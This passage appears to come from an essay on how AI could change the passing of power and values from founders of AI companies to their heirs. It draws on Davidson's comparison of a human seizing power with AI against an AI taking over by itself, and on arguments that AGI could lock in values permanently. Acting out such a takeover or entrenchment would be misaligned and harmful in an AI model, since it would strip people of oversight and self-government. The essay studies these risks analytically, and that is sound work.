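Caplan also argued that to keep up with freer rivals, such regimes have to expose future leaders to outside influences that weaken their commitment to the regime. Family firms may face a milder version of this dilemma when they choose between a faithful heir and an adaptable one. AI could end the dilemma for both. If the AI supplies the competence, a founder can raise the heir entirely among believers and lose little. Caplan did not make this argument about AI, but he warned about solutions to the succession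 problem, and this would be one.

Davidson leans toward thinking that a person who used AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI that took over by itself. He argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that those willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy) and more likely than an AI to act out of sadism or revenge. He acknowledges that an AI's values are much harder to predict than a person's, and that a ruler whose position is secure may have less reason to mistreat anyone.

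Davidson does not discuss heirs, but both of his points about human rulers bear on them. An heir gets power by birth and so need not be the sort of person who would seize it. By regression to the mean, the children of an exceptionally ruthless founder should on average be less ruthless than the founder, and they would be secure in power from the start. If Davidson is right about who seizes power, drift in values after a takeover would probably be an improvement.

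That improvement is far from certain for any one family. A founder with several children can pick the one most like himself, as Rupert Murdoch did. In the experiments in rural Bangladesh, children resembled their parents far more in spitefulness than in altruism. Village children differ greatly from the heirs of AI companies, but the result gives little reason to assume that cruelty fades quickly.

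A founder who lawfully builds an AI company may be nothing like the people Davidson describes. But the co-founders' question to Musk would have been worth asking even if everyone had thought his intentions excellent, because they would not have bound his children. Suppose a founder refuses to use a dominant system against political opponents. If that restraint is as rare and as hard to pass on as the no-layoffs principle was in the model, it has only a 17 percent chance of reaching the great-grandchildren without a break. A break matters more here than in an ordinary firm, because one heir who abandons the restraint could do damage that the next heir, however principled, can't undo.

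A single heir who finds a good founder's restraint inconvenient can abandon it. A gentler heir to a harsh founder, by contrast, still has to decide to give up some power, and may face resistance from relatives and officials who profit from keeping it. This suggests that drift in values between generations is more likely to undo a good founder's legacy than to correct a bad one's.

Competition complicates this further. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that even if AI systems faithfully follow the goals of some people or groups, civilization could still head toward outcomes that nobody wants, such as growth for growth's sake. Rivals can limit the damage a bad heir does, but they can also make it harder for a good heir to keep the founder's costly safety rules. The company may lose customers to a competitor without such rules, and the heir then has to choose between keeping the rules and keeping the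 company in business. If the heir drops the rules, someone comparing the founder's conduct with the heir's would record drift even if the heir's values had not changed.

Technology might also stop drift altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, far into the future, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. In the model of fading values, this is like raising the rate at which parents pass on their values from 50 percent to almost 100. At 99 percent, each of the founder's great-grandchildren would have a 97 percent chance of holding a rare principle, compared with 21 percent when the rate is 50 percent.

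Their claim is about what would be possible, for good values and bad ones alike. Some lawyers are already considering a modest version. Murphy, in *Legacy Planning, Once Removed*, a podcast by a trusts lawyer, describes a "settlor-trained AI" trustee, a program that would continue to give the guidance of the settlor (the person who set up the trust) after the settlor's death. When a trust tries to preserve a political outlook, someone has to decide decades later what the founder would have wanted, and such a trustee could address that weakness. Murphy also warns of pitfalls. An obvious one is that a program that learned a founder's views at 60 would keep applying views the founder might have dropped at 70.

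What an heir inherits would then depend on who can change the system's instructions. If only the founder can, the heir gets an income and a title, and the founder's mistakes stay in force along with the founder's principles. If the heir can too, the heir can also make their own values permanent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each person in control has a one-in-three chance of making their values permanent. The founder would do so in 33 percent of families and the founder's child in another 22 percent, so drift would end within two generations in more than half of them. The people most attached to power would probably be the most likely to do this, so drift would have the least time to moderate the values of the families where moderation was most needed.
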